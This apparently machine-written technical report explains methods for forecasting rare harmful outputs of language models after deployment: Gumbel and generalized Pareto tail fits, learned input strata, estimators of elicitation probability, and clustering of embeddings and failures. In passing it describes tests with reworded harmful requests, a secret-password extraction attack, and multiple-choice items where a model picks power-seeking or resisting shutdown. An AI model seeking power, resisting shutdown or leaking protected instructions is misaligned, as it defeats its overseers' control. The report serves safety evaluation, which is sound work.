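# Learning input strata for rare language model failures from embeddings and failure clusters

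## Why can one tail fitted to all prompts give the wrong forecast?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the text that a user or another program sends it. Before release, developers run the model on a set of test prompts and look for harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A well-trained model fails on few or none of these prompts. After release, people send it far more prompts, and failures too rare to appear in the test start to occur. Forecasting rare failures means using the test results to estimate how often, or how badly, the model will fail after release.

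Learning input strata is a way to improve such forecasts. Strata are non-overlapping groups that together cover all inputs, with a rule that assigns any new prompt to its group before anyone sees the model's answer. Pollsters do something similar when they split voters by region and estimate each region separately. "Learning" the strata means finding the groups from data instead of defining them beforehand. The reason to do this is a weakness in the simplest forecast, which pools all the prompts and extrapolates from the riskiest few.

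### Elicitation probabilities and scores

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Even a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that deployed models can show behaviour that testers would almost never see.

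Testing a prompt only a few times can miss part of the risk because a model samples its replies randomly. The same prompt can draw a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

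The useful quantity is therefore each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour of concern. It can be tiny but still above zero, so a tester can measure it even on prompts that never visibly failed. Estimating it by brute-force sampling takes a lot of compute, though more efficient estimators exist.

Jones and colleagues convert this probability p into an elicitation score:

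ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a prompt is more likely to fail. A prompt that fails once in a million answers scores about −2.6, one that fails 1% of the time about −1.5, one that fails half the time 0.37, and one that fails 99% of the time 4.6. The double logarithm spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, which keeps differences among very small probabilities visible.

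### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues call their forecast the Gumbel-tail method. The tail is the thin upper end of the scores, where the riskiest prompts lie. Gumbel is a term from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the survival function (the share of prompts that score above a given level) falls along a straight line in the far tail.

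1. Compute the elicitation score of each of the m evaluation prompts and keep the ten highest.
2. Give each of these ten an estimated survival. With 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S is the survival and a is negative.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which the line reaches log(1/n). This is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
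5. Convert that score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the riskiest prompt among the n.

The reason to expect a Gumbel tail on this scale is an analogy with how a model's loss falls as training grows. The analogy is only suggestive, so the method has to be judged by its results.

The main test concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Anthropic's Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly scored each prompt by the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Another test used multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal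 baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the evaluation scores and extrapolates from the curve.

| What the forecast predicts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
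| Riskiest prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are average absolute errors in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. For the riskiest prompt on dangerous substances, the Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they falsely reassure developers.

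Jones and colleagues also report that the forecast was within one power of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method would then usually be accurate but sometimes badly wrong, and the ten highest scores don't show which forecasts are the bad ones.

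Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the line is fitted to only ten scores, so it depends on which prompts happened to be in the evaluation set, and that this set may be too small to reach the true extreme tail. They also note that their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluations, and that they did not study shifts in the kinds of prompt between the two. All 100,000 prompts for a substance came from one generator following one set of instructions, so they were probably far more uniform than public traffic and less likely to include a small, unusually dangerous group that the evaluation would miss.

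### Thresholds, exceedances and the generalized Pareto distribution

A straight line is only one form that a tail can take. The standard way to allow for the others starts from a threshold u, a high cut-off on the score. An exceedance is an observation that lies above the threshold, and the exceedance rate is the share of prompts in a group whose score passes it. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which *Modeling Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* (2026), a physics paper, sets out, the tails of a broad class of distributions converge beyond a high enough threshold to one family, the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Under a GPD, the chance that an exceedance lies more than y above the threshold is

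(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) applies this formula to severity scores from language model evaluations. The scale, σ, sets how spread out the exceedances are. The shape, ξ (the Greek letter xi), sets the kind of tail:

- With ξ above zero the tail is heavy. It falls as a power of y, and very high scores are much less surprising than they would be under a bell curve.
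- With ξ equal to zero the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail.
- With ξ below zero the tail is bounded and stops at u − σ/ξ.

Many statisticians call the power 1/ξ of a heavy tail the tail index, but some works, including *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011), use that name for ξ itself.

The Gumbel-tail line is the case ξ = 0, with a scale of −1/a. A forecaster who uses it fixes the shape in advance, so the ten scores determine only the line's position and slope. Fitting ξ, σ and the exceedance rate is more flexible, but it needs more data and requires choosing a threshold. When the data have a single tail, the threshold can be chosen by the usual practice, which *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* describes as taking the lowest threshold above which the estimates stop changing.

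### A group of one prompt in a thousand

Suppose that 99.9% of prompts belong to a common group and 0.1% to a rare one. Let s be the height of a prompt's score above some low reference level. In the common group the chance that a score exceeds s is exp(−2s). In the rare group it is exp(−s/2), which falls four times more slowly on a log scale. For all prompts together, the survival is

S(s) = 0.999 × exp(−2s) + 0.001 × exp(−s/2)

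At low scores, the rare group contributes little to the tail. About 1 prompt in 100 is a common prompt scoring above s = 2.3, and only about 1 in 3,200 is a rare one. The two groups contribute equally near s = 4.6, at about 1 in 10,000 each, and above that the rare group contributes more. The probability of scoring above s = 7 is about 1 in 1.2 million from the common tail alone, but about 1 in 32,000 from the mixture, some 37 times higher.

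s is measured from an arbitrary reference level, so it is not the elicitation score itself. If s = 0 corresponds to an elicitation score of −5, for example, the highest of 1,000 common prompts typically has an elicitation probability just under 1%, while a prompt at s = 7 shows the behaviour in about 87% of its answers. A developer would see mostly safe prompts and no direct sign of the dangerous ones.

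An evaluation of 1,000 prompts contains one prompt from the rare group on average, and about 37% of such evaluations contain none. Even when one is present, its score may not be among the ten highest, so in roughly three out of four evaluations the ten highest scores all come from the common group. The line that the Gumbel-tail method fits to those scores then has a slope near −2. Its forecast for the score that one prompt in a million exceeds is about 6.9, while the true value is about 13.8.

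If an evaluation contains exactly one rare prompt, that prompt has about a one-in-six chance of scoring highest, and it can then flatten the fitted line considerably. So two developers who follow the same procedure on equally good samples could get very different forecasts. A moderately larger evaluation doesn't solve this. With 10,000 prompts, the rare group still supplies fewer than two of the ten highest scores on average, and it takes about 100,000 prompts before it supplies seven.

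Pooling can also distort the tail's shape. *Modeling Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* notes that a GPD with positive ξ is equivalent to a mixture of exponential distributions whose rates follow a gamma distribution. Many groups with exponential tails can therefore look heavy-tailed when pooled. Conversely, a heavy-tailed group can be so small that the pooled fit doesn't reveal it.

*Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) describes an example of this problem, using GPD fits to Venezuelan rainfall above the 97th and 99th percentiles. Theory favours the higher threshold, yet a catastrophic rainfall seemed compatible only with the fit above the lower one. The paper suggests that a mixture could explain this, with some rain coming from a process with a bounded tail and some from a process with a very heavy one, but it does not claim to have identified the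 two kinds of rain.

### What happens on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined the Gumbel-tail forecast directly and name its two assumptions. Log survival must stay nearly linear all the way out to the deployment's size, and the evaluation set must contain the kinds of prompt that score highest in deployment. For a group that makes up a share ε of all prompts, they give the chance that an evaluation of m prompts misses it while a deployment of n prompts contains it:

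(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

With ε = 0.001, m = 1,000 and a large n, this is the 37% from the example above. They warn that the forecast can vary a great deal when mε is around one, because the fitted line depends on how many rare prompts happen to turn up.

One test with an actual language model was designed to make the forecast too low, and it did. The model's instructions contained a secret password that it must never reveal, and the user prompts tried to extract it. Machine-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The result shows that the mechanism works in a language model, but the test did not measure how often real traffic contains such a group.

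Their evidence from natural prompts comes from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models they tried, by factors of 5 to 246. These factors overstate the typical error because each comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst. In the appendix they claim only that every model's forecast was too low at some of the sizes. Forty-four prompts is also a very small evaluation. No one identified a hidden group behind the errors, and a single tail heavier than exponential would also make forecasts too low.

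Other scores gave the opposite result. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 WildChat prompts to 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores, including reply length and an automatic toxicity rating. They suspect that some of these scores have an upper limit, so the real tail stops while the fitted line continues, but their further checks did not settle whether this was the cause. Part of the overestimate comes from the method itself, because a line fitted through the ten highest scores gives a forecast that is too high on average even when the tail is exactly exponential.

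Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then used a random 30% of these 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions matched closely because a random split leaves several rewordings of nearly every request on each side, so the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests that the evaluation already covered. The split almost guaranteed the representative evaluation set that Schwarzer and Niekum require.

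### Rate, scale and shape

When each group has its own GPD, a stratum can differ from the rest in its exceedance rate, scale or shape, and these have quite different effects on the tail. The table starts from a baseline group with an exceedance rate of 1%, a scale of 0.5 and a shape of zero. It gives the factor by which the chance of a score at least y above the threshold rises when only one of these numbers changes.

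| Change to the baseline | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance rate from 1% to 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Scale from 0.5 to 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 400 |
| Shape from 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | 25 | 3,300 |

A higher exceedance rate multiplies the risk by the same factor at every level above the threshold. If strata differ only in their exceedance rates, the pooled tail above the threshold has the same scale and shape as each stratum's tail, and a single fit works as long as the evaluation and the deployment contain the strata in the same proportions. If the proportions change, for example because a new product brings in more high-risk users, the forecast can be wrong.

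When one group has a larger scale than the other, the gap between them grows as the threshold rises, and the pooled tail bends. In the worked example, both groups have a shape of zero, but the scale is 0.5 in the common group and 2 in the rare one. Because of its larger scale, the rare group also has a higher exceedance rate at any threshold above the reference level.

A heavier shape is the hardest change to notice just above the threshold and the most damaging far above it. In the table, it raises the risk less than doubling the scale does at y = 1, but about eight times more at y = 6. Nearly all the data lie near the threshold, so telling such tails apart can take more exceedances than an evaluation provides.

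A stratum is tail-relevant when its exceedance rate, scale or shape differs enough from the rest to change the forecast. Many real differences between prompts do not affect the forecast. For example, a model may give longer answers in one language than another while the extremes of its risk stay the same.

### Fixed categories and learned strata

Once strata exist, the forecast becomes a weighted sum. If stratum j makes up a share w_j of deployment traffic and has survival S_j(s), then

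S(s) = w_1 S_1(s) + w_2 S_2(s) + …

and each stratum gets its own tail. This is why the membership rule must work before the model answers: the shares have to come from deployment prompts, most of which nobody will ever test for failures.

The obvious strata are categories that people already use, such as topic, language or the policy area a request touches. They are easy to understand, and a classifier can assign new prompts to them. Because people chose them before seeing the failures, chance patterns in the failure data cannot have influenced them.

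A dangerous group of prompts need not follow the boundaries that a topic classifier draws. Angell and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a request, with no intent to attack the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request for demeaning material, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. That is the worst of 25 rewordings, and an estimate as small as the original's is bound to be rough, but direct sampling supports the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 sampled answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the worst rewording. A topic classifier would put both wordings in the same cell, so a single tail for that cell would have the same problem as a single tail for all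 prompts, on a smaller scale.

Developers can test on past traffic instead of choosing categories, so they don't have to anticipate every kind of failure. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) keeps the opening of real, de-identified conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the result. This makes the sample more representative, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such simulation loses resolution when events are sufficiently rare.

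Learned strata come from the data, from similarities among the prompts or from the pattern of high scores and failures. They can pick out a style of wording or a combination of features that nobody had thought to name, as the rewordings require. But because they aren't fixed in advance, they can overfit. An algorithm that looks for groups among a handful of failures may find a pattern that doesn't appear in new data. Learned strata also depend on what the sample contains. In the worked example, more than a third of evaluations of 1,000 prompts include nothing from the rare group, and in those no algorithm that sees only the evaluation prompts can find it.

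## What can strata be learned from when failures are rare?

An algorithm can find a dangerous group of prompts in an evaluation only if something in the data distinguishes them from the other prompts. It needs features, which describe each prompt before the model answers, and a response, which measures how the model behaved on that prompt. Features are often embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. The response can be a yes/no failure label, a graded severity score or an estimated elicitation probability.

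### Labels, severity scores and near misses

A yes/no label needs only one answer and one judgement per request, but when failures are rare, the labels include very few failures to learn from. In the repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues, another of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, failed on one of the 313 requests when it gave only its most likely reply, and on 56 when it was sampled 10,000 times per request. An algorithm trained on the single replies would have one failure to generalise from and would treat the other 55 risky requests as safe.

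Taking more samples of each prompt can still miss rare failures. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.001 shows no failure in 100 samples about 90% of the time, because 0.999^100 is about 0.90. A prompt with a probability of one in a million shows none 99.99% of the time. Both usually get the label "safe", although the first is a thousand times as likely to fail. A tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the first prompt fail at least once.

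Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts fail 1% of the time and the other 950 fail once in 100,000 answers. With one answer per prompt, there is a 60% chance that no answer fails, in which case the labels can't distinguish the 50 prompts from the rest. Anyone who knew each prompt's elicitation probability could still tell them apart.

A graded severity score keeps some of the information that a harmful-or-not label discards. The automatic judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful, so a half-compliant answer gets the same label as a flat refusal. Such near misses can be several times more common than failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had a small story-writing model continue a prompt and scored the stories with a toxicity classifier.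 About 4 stories in 100,000 scored above their original cut-off of 5, and about 29 in 100,000 scored above 3.

However, severity scores can miss differences in failure frequency. A refusal scores zero whether the prompt would draw a harmful answer once in a thousand tries or once in a billion. Mildly bad answers may also come from different prompts than truly dangerous ones. A judge whose scale stops at 1 can make a tail look bounded when the underlying risk is not. Some failures also have no natural degrees, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. An AI agent either deleted important data or it didn't, and no obvious score measures how close it came.

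The elicitation probability avoids most of these problems. It needs only a yes/no judgement of each answer, and it gives every prompt a number on a continuous scale. However, Yang and colleagues calculate that plain sampling needs about 100 billion answers to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a 10% standard error.

### Reading probabilities off the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a fixed sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a tester can calculate it without sampling. Jones and colleagues mostly used this method.

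The calculation is exact, but it covers only one wording. If the sentence counts as the behaviour, its probability is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, and the gap can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a stock sentence such as "Sure, here are the steps" might have a low probability after a dangerous request phrased as a poem. Strata learned from these probabilities could therefore separate prompts by how well the sentence fits them.

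Yang and colleagues use a more flexible version for events of the form "this token appears somewhere in the answer". They let the model write an ordinary answer and, at each position until the token appears, record the probability the model gave it. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over many answers, is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears. Every answer contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events they tested, the standard error was about 1%. The method gave them trustworthy reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion, but it works only when a token or a short list of tokens defines the failure.

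### Importance sampling

For behaviour that only a judge can recognise, importance sampling draws answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, and then corrects for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered version writes it, the estimate from k answers is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the answer fails and 0 otherwise. If half of the altered version's answers fail, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those answers, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

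The method is unbiased provided that the altered model can write every failing answer that the original can. Its accuracy in practice depends on how evenly the alteration raises the probabilities of the different ways of failing. If it makes one style of harmful answer very common and leaves another rare, most runs will miss the second style and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will draw one such answer with an enormous weight and give an estimate that is far too high. Yang and colleagues found severe underestimation when they let the altered model drift too far, and too few failures when they held it too close to the original. The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how uneven the weights are among the answers drawn, so it can be high even when a whole style of failure is missing.

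Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per prompt, leaving out prompts with no failures in those samples. One failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The agreement between their estimates and plain sampling therefore supports estimates of about one in 10,000 and above, but nobody has verified the far smaller estimates that the method also produces.

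They also used 10% of the requests to choose a single altered model, then applied it to all of them. That saves compute, but the alteration may work better for some kinds of request than others. Yang and colleagues instead train an altered copy for each event. Training one for each of thousands of evaluation prompts would take a lot of compute unless one copy could serve many prompts.

### Splitting and reallocation

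A one-in-a-billion event is about as rare as thirty coin tosses that all land heads. Splitting similarly breaks a rare event into a chain of levels, each fairly likely once the one before has happened, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, start with a population of a model's internal states and score each by how close it is to producing a target token. At each level they discard the states that score below a cutoff, copy the rest, and move the copies at random while keeping their scores above the cutoff.

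Parulekar and Liu estimate the chance that a random input makes the target token the model's top choice. An elicitation probability instead holds the prompt fixed and varies the answer, so their results show how splitting behaves on a related problem. They mainly compared splitting with an earlier method that recombines parts of internal states as if they were independent. That method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. Methods that search directly over input text often gave estimates of zero. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the distribution they assumed for the internal states.

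Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to partly written answers, which lets them estimate elicitation probability directly. Their method starts many answers at once with equal weights. At set points, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then gives each group roughly the same number of continuations. If 2 of 100 unfinished answers seem more likely to fail than the rest, they might become 25 copies that share the pair's combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0008 each. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

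All the text comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, but a good grouping makes it less noisy. Early in an answer, the classifier's score was a poor predictor of how the answer would turn out. Liu and colleagues got better results when they grouped answers by the model's internal state first and by the score later.

Keeping the original model also lets developers change the definition of failure after sampling. When Liu and colleagues reused samples collected for a toxicity cut-off of 5 to estimate the chance of exceeding 3, their method was off by 1% to 14%. Two methods that had tuned their sampling to the original cut-off, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. Reusing samples means a developer who wants strata for several levels of severity doesn't have to sample again for each.

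| Method | Models | Probabilities tested | Accuracy | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Five open chat models | About 1 in 10,000 and above | Close to 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer | Unverified below the reference's reach |
| Importance sampling, Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2.6B | Down to 1 in a billion | Below 1 in 10 million, 95% of GPT-2 runs within 1.2 powers of ten on average | Too low when the altered model misses ways of failing |
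| Splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Better than or level with rivals when over- and underestimates count equally | Less bias than rivals, more scatter, some deep underestimates |
| Reallocation, Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 3,500 for stories; 1 in 400 to 1 in 26 for Llama | Llama estimates 14% to 26% off in three harm categories | None on average, but large spread between runs |

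Another 2026 method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, makes repeated small changes to whole texts, guided by a score. Yang and colleagues report that in their tests it never hit events rarer than about one in 100,000. The checks in the table that cover the rarest events come from small models and from events defined by one or a few tokens, while the checks on harmful answers from modern chat models stop at about one in 10,000.

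### What estimation error does to groups

An estimator can be right on average and still be a poor response variable for learning strata, because the learning algorithm gets only one estimate per prompt. Liu and colleagues ran their method repeatedly on one story prompt whose reference probability was 1.24 in 100,000. With good groupings, the estimates averaged between 1.2 and 1.3 in 100,000, but their standard deviation across runs was at least 2 in 100,000. Plain sampling with the same 14,336 answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the best setting only about halved the variance. Good groupings made a larger difference to how often the estimate was zero, which happened in 3% to 9% of runs, compared with about 84% expected under plain sampling. With random groupings, the method returned zero in 91% of runs.

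Prompts with an estimated elicitation probability of zero all get the same elicitation score, whatever their true risk. That score is minus infinity, and if a tester replaces the zeros with a floor such as one in a million, it becomes −2.6 and the prompts form a tight artificial cluster. Sampling noise can also split a uniform group. Suppose every prompt in a group has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and a tester samples each one 100 times. About 90% will have an estimate of zero, and nearly all the rest will have an estimate of 0.01, ten times too high, so the group will look like a large safe group and a small dangerous one.

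When k samples contain no failures, it is safer to treat the zero as an upper limit of about 3/k on the failure probability, with 95% confidence, or 0.03 for 100 samples. A tail fit uses only the scores above a threshold, so zeros do little harm when the threshold is well above that limit.

Errors in the non-zero estimates put some prompts in the wrong group. Suppose that two equally large groups differ tenfold in elicitation probability and that the estimates have normally distributed errors on a log scale. If the typical error is a factor of ten, even the best cut-off misplaces 31% of prompts, compared with about 5% if the typical error is a factor of two. Random errors matter less when the rule uses features of the prompt, because they average out over the many prompts that share a feature.

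Errors that depend on the kind of prompt do not average out. If an altered model reaches failures easily in English and rarely in Turkish, the failure estimates for Turkish prompts will be too low, and an algorithm may wrongly group those prompts into a safe stratum.

Unequal noise can create false strata even without such a bias. If the true scores in a stratum have an exponential tail with rate α, adding independent normal errors with standard deviation s multiplies the chance of passing a high threshold by exp(α²s²/2). With α = 2 and s = 0.5, this factor is about 1.65, so a stratum with noisy estimates can seem to have a 65% higher exceedance rate than an equally dangerous one with exact estimates. For prompts that fail 1% of the time, s = 0.5 corresponds to an error of roughly a factor of ten in the estimated failure rate. Developers can guard against this by estimating some prompts twice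 and comparing the noise across candidate groups.

### A version of the score for heavy-tail methods

Several statistical methods for grouping data by their tails assume a heavy tail. The elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p) violates this assumption if its tail is exponential, as in the Gumbel-tail forecast, but a change of scale fixes this. The derivation is this report's own, and none of the works cited here has tested it on language models.

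1. Define T = 1/(−log p). Since −log p = exp(−ψ), T = exp(ψ).
2. Suppose that above some level u the score has an exponential tail with rate α, so that the chance of ψ exceeding s is C × exp(−αs).
3. T exceeds t exactly when ψ exceeds log t. The chance of this is C × exp(−α log t) = C × t^(−α), for every t above exp(u).

T therefore has a power-law tail with tail index α, where the rate α is minus the slope of the line in the Gumbel-tail forecast. In the earlier example with a rare dangerous group, the common prompts would have a tail index of 2 and the rare ones 0.5, so a method that compares tail indices could in principle separate the two groups.

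Transforming ψ to T adds no information. The Hill estimator, a standard estimate of 1/α for heavy tails, averages log T over the largest observations and subtracts log T at the threshold. Since log T is ψ, this is the average amount by which the highest scores exceed the threshold. T has the small practical advantage that an estimate of zero gives T = 0 instead of ψ = −∞, although the zeros remain tied.

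The result depends on ψ having an exponential tail. If ψ has a heavy tail, the tail of T falls more slowly than any power, and no finite index describes it. If the tail of ψ is bounded, so is the tail of T. Evaluation data may not be enough to tell which case applies, because T varies little when failures are rare. T is 0.07 for a prompt that fails one time in a million and 0.22 for one that fails 1% of the time, so a power law fitted to those prompts covers only a threefold range of T. T reaches 1.4 at a failure probability of 50% and 99 at 99%.

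T is also unsuitable for any method that compares group averages, because a power-law tail with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. In a group like the rare one, with an index of 0.5, the largest observation would dominate the average no matter how many prompts the evaluation contained.

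## Can clusters of embeddings or of failures serve as strata?

Clustering is the usual way to look for groups of prompts that nobody has defined in advance. It clusters prompts by similarity, normally measured by the distance between their embeddings. The clusters do not always come with a rule for assigning new prompts to them, and their members do not always fail more often than other prompts.

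### From prompts to labelled clusters

The usual pipeline has four steps.

1. Embed the prompts. A neural network turns each prompt into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which work as the coordinates of a point. Two requests about the same chemical get nearby points even if they share few words.
2. Reduce the dimensions. With thousands of numbers per prompt, all distances start to look alike and dense regions are hard to find. UMAP, a common method, links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points in a smaller space so that linked points stay close. It preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances between far-apart groups.
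3. Cluster the points. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. HDBSCAN instead looks for regions where points are dense. It links crowded points into a tree, raises the required density step by step so that outlying points drop away, and keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of densities.
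4. Label the clusters. A person or a language model reads a few prompts from each cluster and writes a short description.

| Setting | What it controls | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP: number of neighbours | How local the preserved structure is | Broad groupings show up, small ones blur |
| UMAP: minimum distance | How tightly points may pack | Clumps loosen |
| UMAP: output dimensions | How much structure survives | Less distortion, but density is harder to judge |
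| k-means: k | The number of clusters | More and smaller clusters |
| HDBSCAN: minimum cluster size | The smallest group that counts as a cluster | Small groups merge or become noise |
| HDBSCAN: minimum samples | How crowded a point's surroundings must be | More points become noise |

The results depend on these settings, none of which has a correct value. UMAP can also make a smooth cloud of points look clumpy, and HDBSCAN will then label the clumps as clusters. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026), a study of how 18 models fail on benchmark questions, used 15 neighbours, 30 output dimensions and a minimum cluster size of 10. One run gave 25 clusters and a rerun gave 23, which Saban attributes to random seeding.

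K-means assigns a new prompt to the cluster with the nearest centre, so it needs no separate membership rule. However, it puts every prompt in some cluster, and a few unusual prompts usually end up in a large one. HDBSCAN has no built-in rule for new prompts, although its standard software can assign them approximately.

HDBSCAN also leaves some points out of its clusters, labeling them as noise when their surroundings are too sparse. These can be a large share of the data. When Saban clustered hard questions by meaning alone, 45% were labeled noise. Someone looking only for the main themes can ignore these points, but a forecaster can't, because strata have to cover every input. The noise can be made its own stratum, which is valid but uses a single tail for unrelated prompts. Alternatively, each noise point can be added to its nearest cluster, which makes the clusters less uniform.

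Clustering could easily label a rare dangerous group as noise. With a minimum cluster size of 10, a group that makes up one prompt in 1,000 needs about 10,000 evaluation prompts to have ten members on average, and those ten must also lie close together.

### Why a cluster of failures has no failure rate

A developer who clusters all the evaluation prompts can compute each cluster's failure rate by dividing its failures by its total number of prompts. Clustering only the failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the clusters leave out the successes needed for that total.

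Suppose an evaluation of 10,000 prompts produces 100 failures, and clustering those failures gives one group of 20 about chemistry and another of 20 written in verse. If the evaluation contains 2,000 chemistry prompts and 50 prompts in verse, the failure rates are 1% and 40%, even though the clusters are the same size. Chemistry prompts fail exactly as often as prompts in general, and their failures form a cluster only because the evaluation contains so many chemistry prompts.

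In general, if f(x) is the density of evaluation prompts around a point x in the embedding space, p(x) is their elicitation probability and p̄ is the average elicitation probability, the density of failures is

f_fail(x) = f(x) × p(x) / p̄

when each prompt gets one sampled answer. A dense patch of failures can therefore come from a high p(x) or just a high f(x), and the failures alone can't show which.

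*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using two measures. A group's coverage is its share of all the model's errors, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the example above, both groups have a coverage of 20%, but the error ratio is about 0.01 for chemistry and 0.67 for verse. An error ratio of r corresponds to a failure rate of r/(1 + r), so in a group that meets the paper's cut-off of 0.5, the model is wrong at least a third of the time.

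They applied this to 4,900 school maths problems, grouped by 49 educational standards, and set aside one standard on which accuracy was 0%. For GPT-4o, one group passed the cut-off and contained 11.2% of the model's errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five groups passed and together contained 37.6%. These groups already qualify as strata because the standards existed before anyone saw the errors and apply to any new problem.

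### Turning a failure cluster into a stratum

A second problem is that developers often cluster failures by embedding text that includes the model's answer or a description of what went wrong. This helps with debugging because the model can fail on two questions about the same topic for different reasons. But a new prompt has no answer yet, so developers can't place it in such a cluster.

The repair for both problems is to use the failure cluster only as a source of examples:

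1. Set aside a random part of the evaluation prompts.
2. Cluster the failures in the rest, using the model's answers if they help.
3. Train a classifier to recognise each cluster's failures from features of the prompt alone. If a prompt fits several clusters, assign it to the best match, and put all unmatched prompts in a remainder stratum.
4. Apply the classifier to every prompt that was set aside, whether it failed or not, and count the members and the failures in each stratum.
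5. Apply it to a sample of deployment prompts to estimate each stratum's share of traffic. This needs no answers or labels.

Suppose a rule learned from a cluster of failures picks out 400 of 10,000 set-aside prompts, and the model failed on 20 of those 400. The stratum's failure rate is 5%. If the rule had picked out 2,000 prompts with 20 failures, the rate would be 1%, and if that matched the overall rate, the cluster would not help predict how often the model fails. If the prompts had not been set aside before the rule was learned, the rule would pick out the failures it was learned from, and the measured rate would be too high.

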